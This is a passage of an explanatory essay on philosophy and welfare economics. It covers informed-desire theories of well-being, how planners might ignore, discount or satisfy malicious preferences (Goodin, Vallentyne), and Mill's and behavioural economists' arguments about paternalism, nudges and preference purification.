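Brandt admitted that, surprisingly, his definition counts a desire as rational if someone learned it so firmly when young that no information will shift it. Sennett objects that this would include the desires of a compulsive eater who knows all about the danger to his health, and of an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family, his job and his friends. If a psychotic patient didn't respond to facts at all, every one of her desires would be rational by this definition. Sennett suggests a third category, "non-rational", for desires that facts neither weaken nor strengthen. A desire that survives Brandt's procedure may still not be sensible, because surviving it shows at most that the desire doesn't depend on a mistake.

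The procedure can also remove sensible desires. Suppose a man has decided to give his sister a kidney, and every evening for the month before the operation he watches a film of kidney surgery. Everything in the film is true and relevant, and he may well lose his nerve. It is hard to say that his wish to help her was irrational, or that he understood the decision better after thirty evenings than after one. Pictures of his sister on dialysis would have been just as accurate and might have strengthened his resolve.

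Peter Railton's version separates the person who has the information from the person whose good is in question. Suppose our walker is also lost. If she were fully informed, she would know the way and have no use for a map. So if we asked what her informed self would want for its own use, we would conclude that maps are no good to people who are lost. Railton asks instead what her informed self would want her to want in her actual situation, and that would include a map.

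Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that such an adviser could not want the walker to have an irrational desire, so what it could reasonably recommend is limited by the information it could reliably get across to her. Suppose there is a clean spring on the far side of a steep hill, but she has no reason to suspect it. It would be irrational for her to want to climb the hill while she is so thirsty. Yet the spring would do her good whether or not anyone could tell her about it.

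### Whose advice is it?

An adviser who knew everything about all the lives you might lead would be very unlike you. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that this makes the adviser's wishes a poor guide to your good, because your good has to connect with things you care about. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her article, gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser would have to empathise with the friends to understand how this makes them feel. But if the woman has no such empathy, she may not care what an empathetic version of herself would want, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie merely because an imaginary chocolate-lover would.

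The objection is serious for desire theorists because it uses their own starting point, that a person's good must not be "alien" to her own goals, as *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* puts it. They adopted the theory so that nobody could impose a good on her from outside, but it now lets an extremely well-informed stranger do so.

Sobel replies that something needn't be alien to a person just because she doesn't want it yet. A visitor to an unfamiliar town has good reason to ask the locals where to eat, even though their answers might give him new desires. That is fair, but the visitor already likes good food, whereas Rosati's objection concerns advice that makes sense only to someone with different feelings.

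Rosati also doubted that a single adviser could compare very different lives. You can easily choose between peach and liquorice ice cream, because tasting one doesn't change what you think of the other. But as Norlin explains the argument, you have to be one sort of person to fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, and a different sort to fully appreciate a life of cheerful insensitivity. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that it would have no character of its own on which to base a preference.

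Sobel (1994) had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, arguing that the whole approach is unworkable. One of his examples is a first kiss. After experiencing several possible first kisses, you would no longer be someone who had never kissed anybody, so you could not find out what the next one would have been like. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, and Don Loeb also criticised the approach. Sobel recalls that all four critics doubted that anyone could have a perfect forecast of every life open to them.

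*Against utilitarianism*, an online summary of Sobel's argument by the writer Gwern, describes two ways an adviser might try to get round this. It could live the lives one after another and remember them all, but then it would know too much to live the later ones as you would. Or it could forget each life before starting the next. It would then judge each life as an insider, but its judgements might contradict one another, and it would need another way to decide which to trust. Sobel also suggested that an adviser who had seen so much might find our actual lives so pathetic that it wished us dead.

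Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not impossible. One reader of Gwern's summary proposed that if some well-informed versions of a person would choose one life and others would choose another, neither life is better for that person. This is reasonable in the case of Paul, who could be a struggling artist or a contented banker. There may be no answer to which life is better for him, and a theory that always gave one would be too strong.

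The objections apply mainly to theories that require full information about whole lives. The walker can learn that the river is polluted by reading a sign, without becoming a different person. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments are compatible with theories that require less, such as what a person would want if she knew everything that she is capable of knowing. Williams required only that a person have no relevant false beliefs. These more modest theories can explain what is wrong with the walker's preference, and with Ron's, without addressing Paul's case.

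### Why correct preferences at all?

In a 2005 article, David Enoch questions whether desire theorists are entitled to make even a modest correction to our desires. He compares it to changing a watch's battery, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch with a good battery is more likely to be right. If the time were simply whatever your watch showed, the watch could never be wrong, and there would be no point in changing the battery. Desire theorists hold that things are good for us because we want them, so Enoch asks why they should want to improve our desires before using them to determine what is good for us. If their reason is that informed desires are a better guide to what is good for us, they seem to believe that something is already good for us independently of our desires.

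People who count informed desires might defend this by saying that it gives more plausible results. Enoch thinks this isn't enough, because anyone could patch a theory until it gave the results they wanted. He accepts that someone trying to revise our ordinary idea of value, and not just describe it, would be in a better position.

Sobel replies that there is something to get right beforehand, but that it is what the options are like, not what is good for the person. Researchers who want to know which ice cream you like best will let you rinse your mouth between flavours, and will vary the order so that the taste of your toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same one. They do this so that you react to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste, and they don't need any prior view about which flavour is or ought to be your favourite.

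Sobel argues that a desire based on a false picture is a desire for the option as the person imagines it. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart is imagining a man, or at least a marriage, that does not exist. This is what we mean when we say that someone got what she asked for and found that it wasn't what she really wanted. If things are good for us because we desire them, it seems natural to give more authority to desires for things as they actually are.

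One might reply that the taster wanted an enjoyable flavour all along, and only learned from the test how to get one. Her mistake would then be like that of the man with the petrol. Donald Hubin defends desire theories along these lines. He argues that when someone is disappointed by what he thought he wanted, this is a sign that he never had a basic desire for it. Enoch objects to this too, asking why basic desires should count when others don't. He argues against Sobel's reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

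Sobel's argument seems stronger when the mistake is about the thing a person wants. But his reply fits the river case less well. The walker knows what it is like to quench her thirst, and she forecasts that part accurately. She doesn't know what the next two days will bring, and Heathwood's simpler explanation already covers that.

Sobel's reply also does not justify everything that these theories ask for. A man who is furious with his boss may know exactly what resigning on the spot would be like. Harsanyi would have us wait until he calms down, and Brandt would have him picture his unpaid bills several times a day. Either might be good advice, but neither corrects his view of resigning if that view is already accurate, so Enoch can still ask why the calm man's preference should have more authority than the angry man's. Sobel mentions another possible answer, that a better-informed person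 is more rational, and a desire theorist might try to extend it from information to calm. Sobel sets this answer aside because Williams and David Lewis asked only for an accurate view of the options.

### The well-informed sadist

Some cruelty depends on false beliefs. A boy who pulls the legs off crabs because he thinks they feel nothing may stop once he is convinced that they feel pain. Any of these theories would disregard his original preference and count the one he would have after learning this.

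A sadist's preference depends on knowing that his victim suffers. Sidgwick's perfect forecast would give him a clearer idea of the pleasure he would get. Brandt's procedure would show him the victim's pain repeatedly and as vividly as possible, which he would probably enjoy. It might change his mind if he already had some sympathy. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* makes a similar point about Brandt's wider moral theory, arguing that a person chooses the kind of society Brandt favours mainly because she is already benevolent, not because she has been through cognitive psychotherapy.

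This is why Harsanyi needed his separate rule against antisocial preferences. A skilled torturer seems to understand pain quite well, because his work depends on it. A defender of informed preferences could insist that anyone who fully grasped another person's pain would want it to stop, but that builds sympathy into the definition of understanding.

Suppose somebody put the chemicals in the river on purpose, because he enjoys imagining walkers being sick beside the path. He has read up on the dose and the symptoms, and he has few false beliefs about what he is doing. He may overestimate how strong the chemicals are, but correcting him would only lead him to pour in more.

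## Should a suspect preference be ignored, discounted or satisfied?

Suppose a man pours chemicals into a river because he enjoys imagining walkers being sick, and the council is considering fencing the river off. The fence would benefit walkers by 50 units, cost taxpayers 45 and cause the man a loss of 8. If the council counts his loss in full, the total loss is 53, which outweighs the benefit. If it ignores his loss, the benefit is greater and the fence goes up. If it counts his loss at half strength, the total loss is 49 and the fence still goes up, but a second man with the same preference would raise the total to 53 and stop it. The council could also count everybody's losses in full but give walkers a right to clean water regardless of the totals.

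### What to filter, and when

The political theorist Robert Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, thinks the usual response to cruel preferences, which is to appeal to rights, gives up on preferences too soon. He would first try to launder them, which means removing or correcting some preferences before adding them up.

Goodin calls this an input filter. Rights mostly work as output filters, which forbid certain results after the government has added up all the preferences. Suppose a right stops the mayor from ordering a man to crawl across the market square. The sixty people who wanted to watch still want him to suffer, and their votes may put the new rubbish tip next to his house. He would need another right to stop that. An input filter would exclude their wish from both decisions.

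Goodin also thinks that counting a degrading preference is itself an insult, even if other considerations outweigh it. If a government weighs a crowd's wish to see a man humiliated and rejects it only because it is slightly too weak, the government has still treated his humiliation as something that might have been worthwhile.

Goodin argues that people's own preferences often support laundering, even though it may sound like a way of overruling them. Jack the smoker wishes he didn't want cigarettes, so a planner who ignores his craving does what he would prefer. Goodin borrows a less obvious case from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin. A driver knows the risks of not wearing a seat belt but can't be bothered to put one on, even though he has plans and commitments that depend on his staying healthy. Goodin would disregard the driver's stated preference because it conflicts with what those plans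 imply.

For meddlesome preferences, which concern other people, Goodin suggests that people might agree to give up their own if everyone else does the same. Catholics and Protestants who would each like to ban the other's services may both prefer a government that ignores both wishes. But a majority that expects to remain a majority gains nothing from this bargain. Goodin accepts that some minorities will never have anything to offer in return, and that only people's moral principles can protect them.

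Goodin's argument about sadists adapts Hegel's point that a master gets no real recognition from a slave whom he regards as a thing. In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, the book that contains the chapter, Goodin argues that a sadist enjoys kicking a man more than a dog only because society recognises that a man has greater dignity. The sadist's own preferences therefore imply that public policy should uphold human dignity, even if he demands the opposite. The argument is ingenious but not very convincing. A guard may only want his prisoner to feel humiliated, and the prisoner will feel humiliated whether or not the law recognises his dignity. It would also be strange to respect the prisoner in order to preserve a sadist's enjoyment of kicking him.

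Goodin also endorses Harsanyi's appeal to sympathy and concedes that planners may eventually need ideals that don't come from anyone's preferences. His method seems to handle the preferences of smokers better than those of sadists.

People launder some of their own preferences when they make decisions together. Observers of village meetings in Thailand found that villagers often voted on public works differently than they had said they would, and that community values mattered more as the discussion went on. Goodin thinks elections have a similar effect. One vote hardly ever decides the result, so voters gain almost nothing by voting selfishly, while voting for what they think is right may please them even if their side loses. But voters also lose almost nothing by voting out of spite, and Goodin admits that elections would not filter out "principled malevolence".

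Goodin's practical proposal is a modest rule for legislative debate. The rules of the United States Congress have forbidden members to disparage any state of the Union, and he would extend that protection to groups of citizens, so that nobody could defend a bill on racist grounds. Members could still vote for it on those grounds. He calls the result "little more than a polite fiction", though he thinks it would help to protect people's self-respect. It would do little for the man in the market square if the mayor could think of another reason for the order.

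### Disco or opera?

Vallentyne (1991), in *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare*, looks for a position between counting suspect welfare in full and ignoring it. A person's full utility is their welfare from all sources, including malice and envy. Their reconstructed utility is their welfare after the suspect parts are removed or repaired under a moral theory. Vallentyne leaves the definition of "suspect" to each moral theory.

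In his first example, Robert can play either disco or opera for Maria. He likes them equally, while she likes only disco. But Robert also enjoys making Maria listen to music she dislikes, and this enjoyment is suspect. In the second example, Maria also has a suspect wish that Robert should listen to opera, and getting this wish more than makes up for having to hear the opera herself.

| Example | Music | Reconstructed utility (Robert + Maria) | Full utility (Robert + Maria) |
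|---|---|---|---|
| First | Disco | 60 + 60 = 120 | 60 + 60 = 120 |
| First | Opera | 60 + 0 = 60 | 120 + 0 = 120 |
| Second | Disco | 60 + 60 = 120 | 60 + 60 = 120 |
| Second | Opera | 60 + 0 = 60 | 120 + 70 = 190 |

If we count all welfare in the first example, disco and opera tie, so a utilitarian may play either. But opera ties only because Robert's malicious pleasure makes up for the 60 that Maria loses, and she could fairly complain about that. Ignoring suspect welfare gives the better answer here, which is disco.

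In the second example, disco still wins by 120 to 60 if we ignore suspect welfare, yet both people would be better off with opera. Similarly, a society that considered only Prude's and Lewd's personal preferences would choose an outcome that both liked less than another.

Vallentyne proposes four conditions. They start from what would be best if only reconstructed utility counted. Call any such option a clean winner.

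1. **No Worsening.** An option is impermissible if it gives someone less full utility than every clean winner would give that person.
2. **Restricted Impermissibility.** If some option passes the No Worsening test and would also be permissible if all welfare counted, then anything that would be impermissible if all welfare counted is impermissible.
3. **Restricted Permissibility.** Any option that passes the test and would be permissible if all welfare counted is permissible.
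4. **Conflict Resolution.** If no option does both, discard those that fail the test and judge the rest as if all welfare counted.

Disco is the clear winner in both examples. In the first, opera would leave Maria with 0 instead of 60, so No Worsening forbids it. Disco satisfies No Worsening and ties with opera for the highest full total, so Restricted Permissibility allows it. Restricted Impermissibility has no effect because of the tie.

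In the second example, opera gives both of them more than disco, so it passes the test. It also has the higher full total, so Restricted Permissibility allows opera and Restricted Impermissibility forbids disco.

Conflict Resolution doesn't apply to either case, so Vallentyne adds a jazz record that neither Robert nor Maria likes. Because of their suspect preferences, jazz would give Robert a full utility of 50 and Maria 150. The total of 200 is the highest of the three records, but Robert would get less than the 60 he gets from disco. No Worsening therefore rules out jazz, and Conflict Resolution selects opera over disco.

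Together, the conditions use reconstructed utility to set a floor for each person and maximise full utility without letting anyone fall below it. The man in the market square can't be left worse off than he would be if nobody made him crawl, so no crowd is big enough to justify giving the order without compensating him. This is an advantage over counting the crowd's pleasure at half strength, since a big enough crowd could then still justify the order. Vallentyne briefly considers averaging full and reconstructed utility but doesn't find it promising.

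He also applies the rule to preferences that are suspect only because they are too strong. Suppose Maria is obsessed with music and gets 600 from Bach and 550 from Beethoven, while Robert gets 50 from Bach and 60 from Beethoven. Bach has the higher full total, by 650 to 610. If a reasonable theory would divide Maria's figures by ten, Beethoven has the higher clean total, by 115 to 110, and under No Worsening Maria may not impose Bach on Robert.

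### Is the floor in the right place?

Vallentyne agrees that utilitarianism is deeply flawed, but argues that suspect welfare is a problem for any theory that bases what is permissible partly on promoting welfare, including theories that aim to distribute it equally. The problem therefore matters even to readers who think utilitarianism is too flawed to be worth repairing.

The philosopher Will Kymlicka objected to the idea that playing disco in the second example would be wrong. He argued that lending someone your car would be nice, but you might not wrong them by refusing. Vallentyne replied that refusing someone a benefit is wrong when nobody would lose anything by providing it.

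No Worsening also lets one person's small loss block large gains to many others. Vallentyne's two main replies are that the gains look less attractive once we remember they come from envy, malice or racism, and that in real life the many can nearly always compensate the few.

Whether a suspect preference should be ignored depends on what a theory considers suspect. Suppose a village wants to bring home the body of a drowned sailor, but the owner of the only boat would lose a morning's fishing. A theory like Dworkin's, which disregards preferences about what happens to other people, would treat the villagers' wish as suspect, even though it isn't nasty. It would be better to let the villagers pay the owner than to ignore their wish.

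But compensation causes a problem in the market square case. Suppose each of the sixty onlookers gives up money worth 1.8 units to them, and the man receives the resulting 108. He loses 100 by crawling, so he ends up 8 ahead. Each onlooker gains 2 and pays 1.8, so ends up 0.2 ahead. Nobody falls below the floor, and the full total is 20 higher than if the mayor did nothing. If these are the options, Vallentyne's rule requires the mayor to order the paid crawl. The man doesn't have to agree to it, whereas Prude could refuse Lewd's bargain. Goodin's complaint about official insults seems right here.

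Vallentyne discusses a more technical objection in an appendix. Economists often assume that a permissible option stays permissible when some other option is no longer available. His rule breaks this condition, which Sen called Alpha. Suppose Robert, Maria and Sue each care only about how much richer they are than the poorest of the three. Suppose also that, under some theory, this preference is suspect and their reconstructed utility is the money they get.

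| Division | Money (Robert, Maria, Sue) | Total money | Full utility | Total full utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $60, $60, $60 | $180 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Robert ahead | $60, $40, $30 | $130 | 30, 10, 0 | 40 |
| Sue ahead | $40, $40, $70 | $150 | 0, 0, 30 | 30 |

When all three divisions are available, the equal one is the clean winner and everyone's floor is 0. The rule requires the division with Robert ahead, because it has the highest full total. If the equal division is unavailable, the division with Sue ahead becomes the clean winner. Her floor rises to 30, so the rule requires that division instead. In a similar example, the rule violates a companion condition, Beta, under which two options that are both permissible should remain on a par when new options appear.

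Vallentyne replies that a limit on what we may ask someone to sacrifice should depend on the alternatives, and that other theories, such as David Gauthier's theory of bargaining, also break Alpha. That is a fair answer about consistency, but the example has a more serious problem that he doesn't discuss. When all three divisions are available, his rule takes half of Sue's money and a third of Maria's so that Maria and Robert can feel superior, and none of that money goes to Robert. The floor doesn't protect Sue because the rule measures her loss by her suspect preference. She cares only about being ahead, and she isn't ahead under the equal division either, so she counts as having lost nothing.

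### Two tiers of utility

Discussing James Griffin's book *Well-Being* in *Repugnant Desires and the Two-Tier Conception of Utility*, Powers (1994) says that suspect desires are a problem whether utility means pleasure or the fulfilment of desires. Griffin's reply, *The Distinction Between Criterion and Decision Procedure* (1994), adds that they are also a problem for theories that list several separate values, if pleasure or happiness is on the list. Replacing preferences with such a list would therefore not be enough to deal with the sadist.

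A criterion determines which acts are right, and a decision procedure is a method for choosing what to do. Someone who separates the two could count a sadist's satisfaction in the criterion and still tell officials to ignore it, for example because they might measure it badly or abuse the power to indulge it. This is good advice for most mayors. But this approach has the same weakness as Hare's defence of utilitarianism, since the criterion still favours the order if the crowd would gain more than the man lost. Anyone who thinks the order would be wrong even if the mayor had measured everything correctly has to change the criterion.

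### Love and envy in one wish

Vallentyne's rule assumes that each person has a single reconstructed utility function. He admits that this is controversial, because the suspect parts of a preference may not separate neatly from the rest.

Suppose a mother badly wants her daughter to get into a music school. She loves the girl, but she also envies the neighbours, whose son has applied to a different school. Her satisfaction with the four possible outcomes is as follows:

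| | Neighbours' son gets in | Neighbours' son fails |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter gets in | 12 | 30 |
| Daughter fails | −8 | 0 |

The daughter's school has one place left. Another child would benefit from it just as much, and that child's parents, who envy nobody, would gain 25. To compare the two families, we need to know how much of the mother's wish comes from love. She would gain 30 from her daughter's success if the neighbours' son fails and 20 if he gets in, so the other parents' gain falls between the two. Both figures may include some envy, since success would be a triumph over the neighbours in the first case and would save her from humiliation in the second. We could ask how much she would want her daughter to succeed if she had never met the neighbours, but then she might have envied somebody else or never bought the girl a violin.

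Vallentyne answers that each moral theory can specify its own method of reconstruction, and that we can judge the method by the results of the whole theory. One method he finds especially promising is to treat outcomes as the same if they differ only in ways that shouldn't matter. Here, that would mean counting the daughter's result and ignoring the boy's. But the mother has no single attitude to her daughter's getting in, because it is worth either 12 or 30 to her, depending on the boy's result.

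In a note, he suggests accepting a range of methods. An option is clearly permissible if it is permissible on all of them, clearly impermissible if it is permissible on none, and indeterminate otherwise. If both 20 and 30 are acceptable figures for the mother, it is indeterminate who should get the place. That may be right, but the school still has to choose between the families.

If the place would otherwise stay empty, the school can give it to the daughter without separating the mother's love from her envy, because both favour doing so. The problem arises when we have to weigh the strength of the mother's wish against someone else's.

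Informed preferences face a similar objection, but Fumagalli argues that it is possible to reconstruct them. We can sometimes check such a reconstruction. For example, a doctor can tell Ron that medicine B doesn't work against his pneumonia and see what he asks for next. We can't check what the mother would want without her envy in the same way, because nobody can temporarily remove it and ask her again.

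### Does one rule fit every fault?

Vallentyne's rule works best when one person's malice threatens another. It helps much less when a preference is suspect because of its source. If a decision affects only one person, the floor never stops him from getting whatever gives him the most full utility. So if captors have trained a man to love captivity and nobody else is affected, the rule leaves him in captivity.

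With two people, the result can be worse. Suppose a village can afford either a clinic or a festival. A sick woman there stopped wanting a doctor long ago. If she still wanted one, the clinic would be worth 40 to her. The festival is worth 10 to the headman. A theory that restores her missing wish favors the clinic by 40 to 10. But the clinic adds nothing to her full utility, so her floor is 0, and the festival doesn't put her below it. The festival also has the higher full total, so under the rule the village must hold it. To avoid this, the planner has to give the restored wish some weight in the final decision, as well as using it to set her floor.

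Preferences based on false beliefs don't call for a compromise between two sums either. When welfare means preference satisfaction, Vallentyne, like most desire theorists, counts only preferences that don't depend on beliefs. Ron's wish to get well therefore counts, but his wish for medicine B doesn't. This seems right, since his wanting B for his pneumonia is no reason to give him half a dose of it.

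The legal scholars Adler and Posner want government agencies that compare costs and benefits to construct informed or non-adaptive preferences where people's actual ones are uninformed or adaptive, and to discount preferences that are objectively bad. They also regard disinterested preferences as distorted, because satisfying them doesn't make the person better off. Issues in Science and Technology's *Regulatory tool*, a review of their later book, gives the example of someone who wants an Alaskan coastline to stay pristine but will probably never go there. On their approach, this wish might get less weight than a local resident's wish for an oil industry job, though the reviewer notes that an environmentalist might see it the other way round. Leaving out the wish makes sense if the agency is measuring who would be better off, but it would need another argument for ignoring the wish when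 deciding whether to allow drilling.

If a preference has two faults, it matters which one the planner deals with first. A shopkeeper might want the woman across the street to lose her business because he wrongly thinks she reported him to the tax office. His wish is spiteful and rests on a false belief. If the planner deletes the wish, the shopkeeper has no say about her business. If the planner corrects the belief first, the shopkeeper may turn out to want her to do well, because her customers often stop at his shop too. If he still wants her ruined once he knows the truth, the planner can leave that wish out.

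## Who may judge that another person's preference is suspect?

The planner who deals with the shopkeeper's grudge somehow knows that it is spiteful and rests on a mistake. Real planners, doctors and parents have to judge such things, and they can be as wrong about the shopkeeper as he was about the woman across the street. They may also have much more power over him than he has over her. So even if some preferences are suspect, it might be better if nobody acted on the suspicion, at least when the person would harm only himself.

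### Mill's two arguments

Mill's *On Liberty* gives two arguments for leaving people alone in matters that concern only themselves, one of which is about knowledge. Mill held that even the most ordinary person knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can, and cares far more how their life turns out. Outsiders have to rely on "general presumptions", which may be false and, even when true, may not fit the person being judged.

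Suppose 100 people start work at a factory, and 80 of them would be better off joining its pension scheme. The other 20 have expensive debts and should pay those off first. If all 100 decide for themselves, 70 choose correctly: 56 of the 80 who should join and 14 of the 20 who shouldn't. If the factory makes everybody join, the outcome is right for 80 people, ten more than before. But the 14 who had rightly decided to stay out are now worse off, because the factory acted on a presumption that is right for most of its workers but wrong for them.

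The other argument is about liberty. Mill thought that if a person has tolerable common sense and experience, his own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if some other way would be better in itself. Others may advise him, and even force their advice on him, but "he himself is the final judge". Mill accepts that he will sometimes ignore good advice and make mistakes, but says these do far less harm than letting others constrain him for his own good.

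Evidence that people choose badly therefore weakens the argument from knowledge but has little effect on the argument from liberty. If many of the factory's workers misjudge their own finances, they don't know best, but the decision may still be theirs. Such evidence can still count against Mill's version of the argument from liberty, because he based liberty on utility in a broad sense, including people's development, and not on abstract rights. Anyone who defends liberty that way has to admit that a mistake could outweigh it if the mistake were common and disastrous enough. Someone who thinks Freud simply had a claim to refuse painkillers doesn't have to admit this.

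Even the argument from knowledge still partly holds, because people who judge others' preferences make mistakes too. Mill thought that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it will probably interfere wrongly, since most people go by their own tastes and ignore the convenience of those they censure. Overruling a worker is justified only if the person who overrules her would make fewer mistakes about her life than she does.

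### What people choose depends on how they are asked

In 2001 the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published a study of a large American company that had begun enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically unless they opted out. Previously, employees had to sign up. Of those hired in the year before the change, 49 per cent were in the plan, compared with 86 per cent of those hired afterwards, even though the later group had worked there for less time. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 37 in every 100 employees would be in or out of the plan depending on which choice required them to act.

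The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein think findings like this make some paternalism unavoidable. Their paper *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003) argues that people's preferences are often ill-formed, so default rules and the framing of options are bound to influence what they choose. A company, for example, must have some rule for employees who make no choice. Since the rule will influence them anyway, Thaler and Sunstein argue that the company should steer them towards what is good for them and leave them free to refuse. They later called this a nudge. In the definition quoted in *Libertarian Paternalism* (2016), a nudge changes people's behaviour predictably without forbidding anything or significantly changing their financial incentives, and it must be "easy and cheap to avoid".

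Automatic enrolment could do better than compulsion at the factory. Suppose the 80 who should join all stay in, and eight of the 14 who would have stayed out notice they have been enrolled and leave. Then 88 people end up where they should be. But the other six, who would have chosen correctly if the factory had asked them, stay enrolled because they didn't read a letter.

Even if every arrangement influences people, it doesn't follow that whoever makes the arrangement should steer them toward what she thinks is good for them. The factory could refuse to process anyone's paperwork until they had ticked yes or no. The order of the boxes might still have some effect, but a much smaller one than enrolling people who say nothing.

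Defaults may also be weaker than the participation rates suggest. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, point out that employees often change jobs and then withdraw much of their pension savings. Laibson and Beshears (2024), reporting the same research, put the long-run effect of automatic enrolment at 0.6 per cent of income. Some of the plans also raised contributions automatically, but only 39 per cent of employees in those plans accepted the first increase. These findings suggest that people remain free to refuse, but also that the steering does them less good than hoped.

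### Is there a true preference underneath?

Thaler and Sunstein have said that steering should make people better off "as judged by themselves". They can't infer this judgement from people's choices, because those choices change with the default. Instead, they consider what people would choose if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control.

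Reconstructing such choices is known as preference purification, and it resembles Harsanyi's search for informed preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this approach treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Anyone who can see through the shell can supposedly discover the agent's true preferences.

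Infante and colleagues give the example of Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. The cafeteria's director wants to know which he truly prefers. To find out, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations, and who knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. SuperReasoner would choose the same thing wherever the cake stood if there were a correct way to weigh health against enjoyment for someone like Joe, but Infante and colleagues know of no reason to think there always is. If there isn't, and SuperReasoner feels drawn to whatever is at the front, he makes no error of reasoning by taking it.

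If a rational person must have a fixed ranking of cake and fruit, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and the director would learn very little about Joe from a ranking invented by an imaginary being.

Psychology doesn't show that people have an inner agent with complete and consistent preferences either. Some psychologists distinguish a fast, automatic system in the mind from a slow, reflective one, which could be taken for the true self. The slow system evolved later and seems mainly to help when the fast one has difficulty. Infante and colleagues see no reason to expect it to produce a complete and consistent set of preferences by itself.

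In one experiment, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students, who were given the mug first, wanted $7.12 to sell it. Both groups could go home with either a mug or money, so the difference looks irrational. But the experiment doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clear mistakes, such as when two companies sell exactly the same electricity and a household picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing. Their argument shows that the director can't always defend putting the fruit at the front by saying that Joe really wants fruit, but it doesn't show that she mustn't put it there.

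*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. This avoids the odd psychology of an inner agent who reasons perfectly, but it is less clear that it helps with the mugs, since a student could become consistent by changing either figure. Fanciullo notes in *On Sense and Preference* that even if we could discover what someone's perfectly rational self would prefer, getting it might leave the actual person indifferent, or even deeply upset.

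### Deference without a theory of welfare

Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, argues that we may have reason to defer to Joe's choice between cake and fruit even if he has no true preference, because deference doesn't have to rest on any theory of what makes a life go well. We might defer out of respect for people's autonomy, as with Freud, or because a government should be neutral between different ideas of the good life. An earlier draft, Thoma (2020), also mentions humility about our ability to know what is good for other people, which is close to Mill's argument from knowledge.

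Thoma still allows some choices to count as mistakes. On her account, people want snacks to be tasty, healthy and cheap, and they form a preference for a particular snack only when they have to choose. They can then choose badly by their own standards. A vegetarian with a sweet tooth might turn down a mince pie because she thinks it contains meat, and take something she likes less. An economist can disregard her choice, but only if he has good evidence that she misunderstood what was on offer and would otherwise have chosen differently.

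When there is no such evidence, Thoma defends a cautious rule from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel: one snack is better for a customer than another only if she never takes the second when the first is available. If she never takes liquorice, wherever it is displayed, the director can conclude that she would rather have something else. If she takes chocolate on some days and bananas on others, depending on the display, there is no answer to which is better for her, so the director has no mistake to correct.

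Whoever wants to overrule a choice bears the burden of proof, and most suspicions will not meet it. Thoma remarks that evidence of a mistake is hard to get "short of talking to the agent". This limits economists who work from data, but a doctor or a friend can usually ask the person.

### Whose preferences come under suspicion?

Marxists speak of "false consciousness" when people hold beliefs that serve those who exploit them, and critics often extend the charge to what people want. They make it mostly against women, the poor and minorities. Typical targets are a wife who wants to stay at home, a poor man who opposes taxes on the rich, and an immigrant's daughter who wants an arranged marriage. This is partly because the charge is about oppression, so it can hardly apply to people who aren't oppressed. But the husband's wish to have his wife at home comes from the same customs as hers, and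 few people try to free him from it. If an unjust origin makes her preference suspect, it should make his suspect too.

The charge that someone's preference is suspect is also hard to answer. If the wife says she is happy at home, her critic can treat her happiness as another sign that something is wrong, much as some critics of cosmetic surgery treated satisfied patients as dupes. A fair critic would say in advance what would change his mind. He might agree to drop the charge if she spent a year in a job she liked and still preferred to be at home.

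People who judge others' preferences may have something to gain from calling them suspect. Mill observed that wherever one class dominates, much of a country's morality comes from that class's interests. His examples include the relations between planters and slaves and between men and women. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, an American doctor, claimed that enslaved people who ran away had a mental disease. His diagnosis served slave owners by treating a plainly reasonable desire for freedom as a symptom.

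Mill wrote that in Victorian England a man who behaved eccentrically, "and still more the woman", risked an official inquiry into their sanity. They could lose their property to their relatives, who therefore had a reason to judge them eccentric.

Mill had a blind spot of his own. He excluded "barbarians" from his principle of liberty and thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern them if it improved them. He spent most of his career at the East India Company, which ruled much of India.

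Taking everyone at their word isn't neutral either. An employer who underpays a woman with low expectations has as much of a stake in deferring to her preference as Cartwright's readers had in dismissing one. He will be glad to hear that she is content, and will probably tell her critics to respect her choices.

### From informing to forbidding

Someone who suspects a preference has options between satisfying it and banning it. A pharmacist who has doubts about what a customer wants to buy, for example, can inform him, which is the least intrusive option. Mill thought the law could require warning labels on poisons without infringing anyone's liberty, because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" what he has bought.

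Asking again intrudes slightly more, since the customer has to answer and can tell that someone doubts him, but it lets him correct himself. The statistician Leonard Savage once preferred a guaranteed $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences violated his own theory of rational choice.

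Savage then pictured each gamble as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| Choice | Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Certain prize | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| First | Gamble | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Second | 11 per cent chance | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Second | 10 per cent chance | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

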